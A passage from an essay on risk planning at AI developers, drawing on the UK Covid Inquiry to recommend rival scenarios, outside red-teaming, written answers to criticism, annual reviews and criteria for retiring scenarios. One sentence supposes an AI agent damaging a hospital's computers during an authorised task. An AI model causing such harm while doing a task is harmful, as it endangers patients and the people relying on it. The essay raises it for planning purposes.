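A company can start by giving readiness and strategy separate budgets. It can then keep drilling for the worst scenario without basing its next three years of research on it. This leads to some duplication and a good deal of arguing, because work such as protecting model weights serves both purposes. Separate budgets would also make it harder to move most of the money to one threat if the stakes justified it, so someone senior needs the power to move it and a duty to write down why.

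Planners can also require that every dominant scenario be paired with a serious, plausible rival that the current plan handles badly. For a developer worried mainly about biological weapons, the rival might be an AI agent that damages a hospital's computers during an authorised task, without any bad intent. Hallett suggested a similar method for pandemics, in which planners start with different kinds of disease, work out how severe each could be, and then list the possible responses and their side effects. She wanted the diseases to range from those that kill 0.01% of patients to those that kill 10% or more.

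This takes staff time, which was Hammond's objection, and a team that resents the exercise can complete it by writing a rival scenario nobody would take seriously. It would help if people outside the dominant scenario's team wrote the rival. A few pages would often be enough to find out whether the plan would fail.

The plan itself also needs red-teaming. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* describes Hallett's proposal for teams of scientists, economists and other experts from outside government who would ask "what if" questions. At an AI company, such a team would have to see the budget and the list of rejected scenarios as well as the finished plan. The company would therefore have to share commercial secrets and information that could help an attacker.

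Outside criticism has little effect if managers can ignore it. Mark Walport, then Britain's chief scientific adviser, told the prime minister in 2013 that the national risk assessment did too little to guide prevention. He raised the point with officials twice in 2014 and later said he had begun to sound "like a broken record". A company could keep managers from ignoring criticism by requiring the plan's owner to answer each one in writing by a fixed date. This would take managers some time and occasionally embarrass them.

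Scheduled reviews keep a plan from staying in place through neglect, as Britain's did. Hallett recommended a full reassessment of national strategy at least every three years. The UK Government thought a single UK-wide strategy would be unwieldy and preferred plans for particular risks, which it could update more often. Three years is far too long for AI, but reviewing everything each month would leave researchers too little time to finish their work. It seems reasonable to review all the scenarios annually, and again after any serious incident that none of them covered.

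Finally, planners should write down what evidence would justify retiring a scenario or cutting its funding. A period without attacks is weak evidence, because five years without one are 99% likely if the annual chance is 0.2%, and still 90% likely if it is 2%. Evidence about a step in the scenario is more useful. For example, if every DNA supplier screened its orders and repeated tests showed that attackers couldn't get around the screening, a developer might reasonably move some biology researchers to other work. Retiring a scenario too early is dangerous, because a specialist team takes years to rebuild and attackers may return to a route that nobody is watching. The developer should therefore keep the monitoring and the annual drill after the researchers have moved on.
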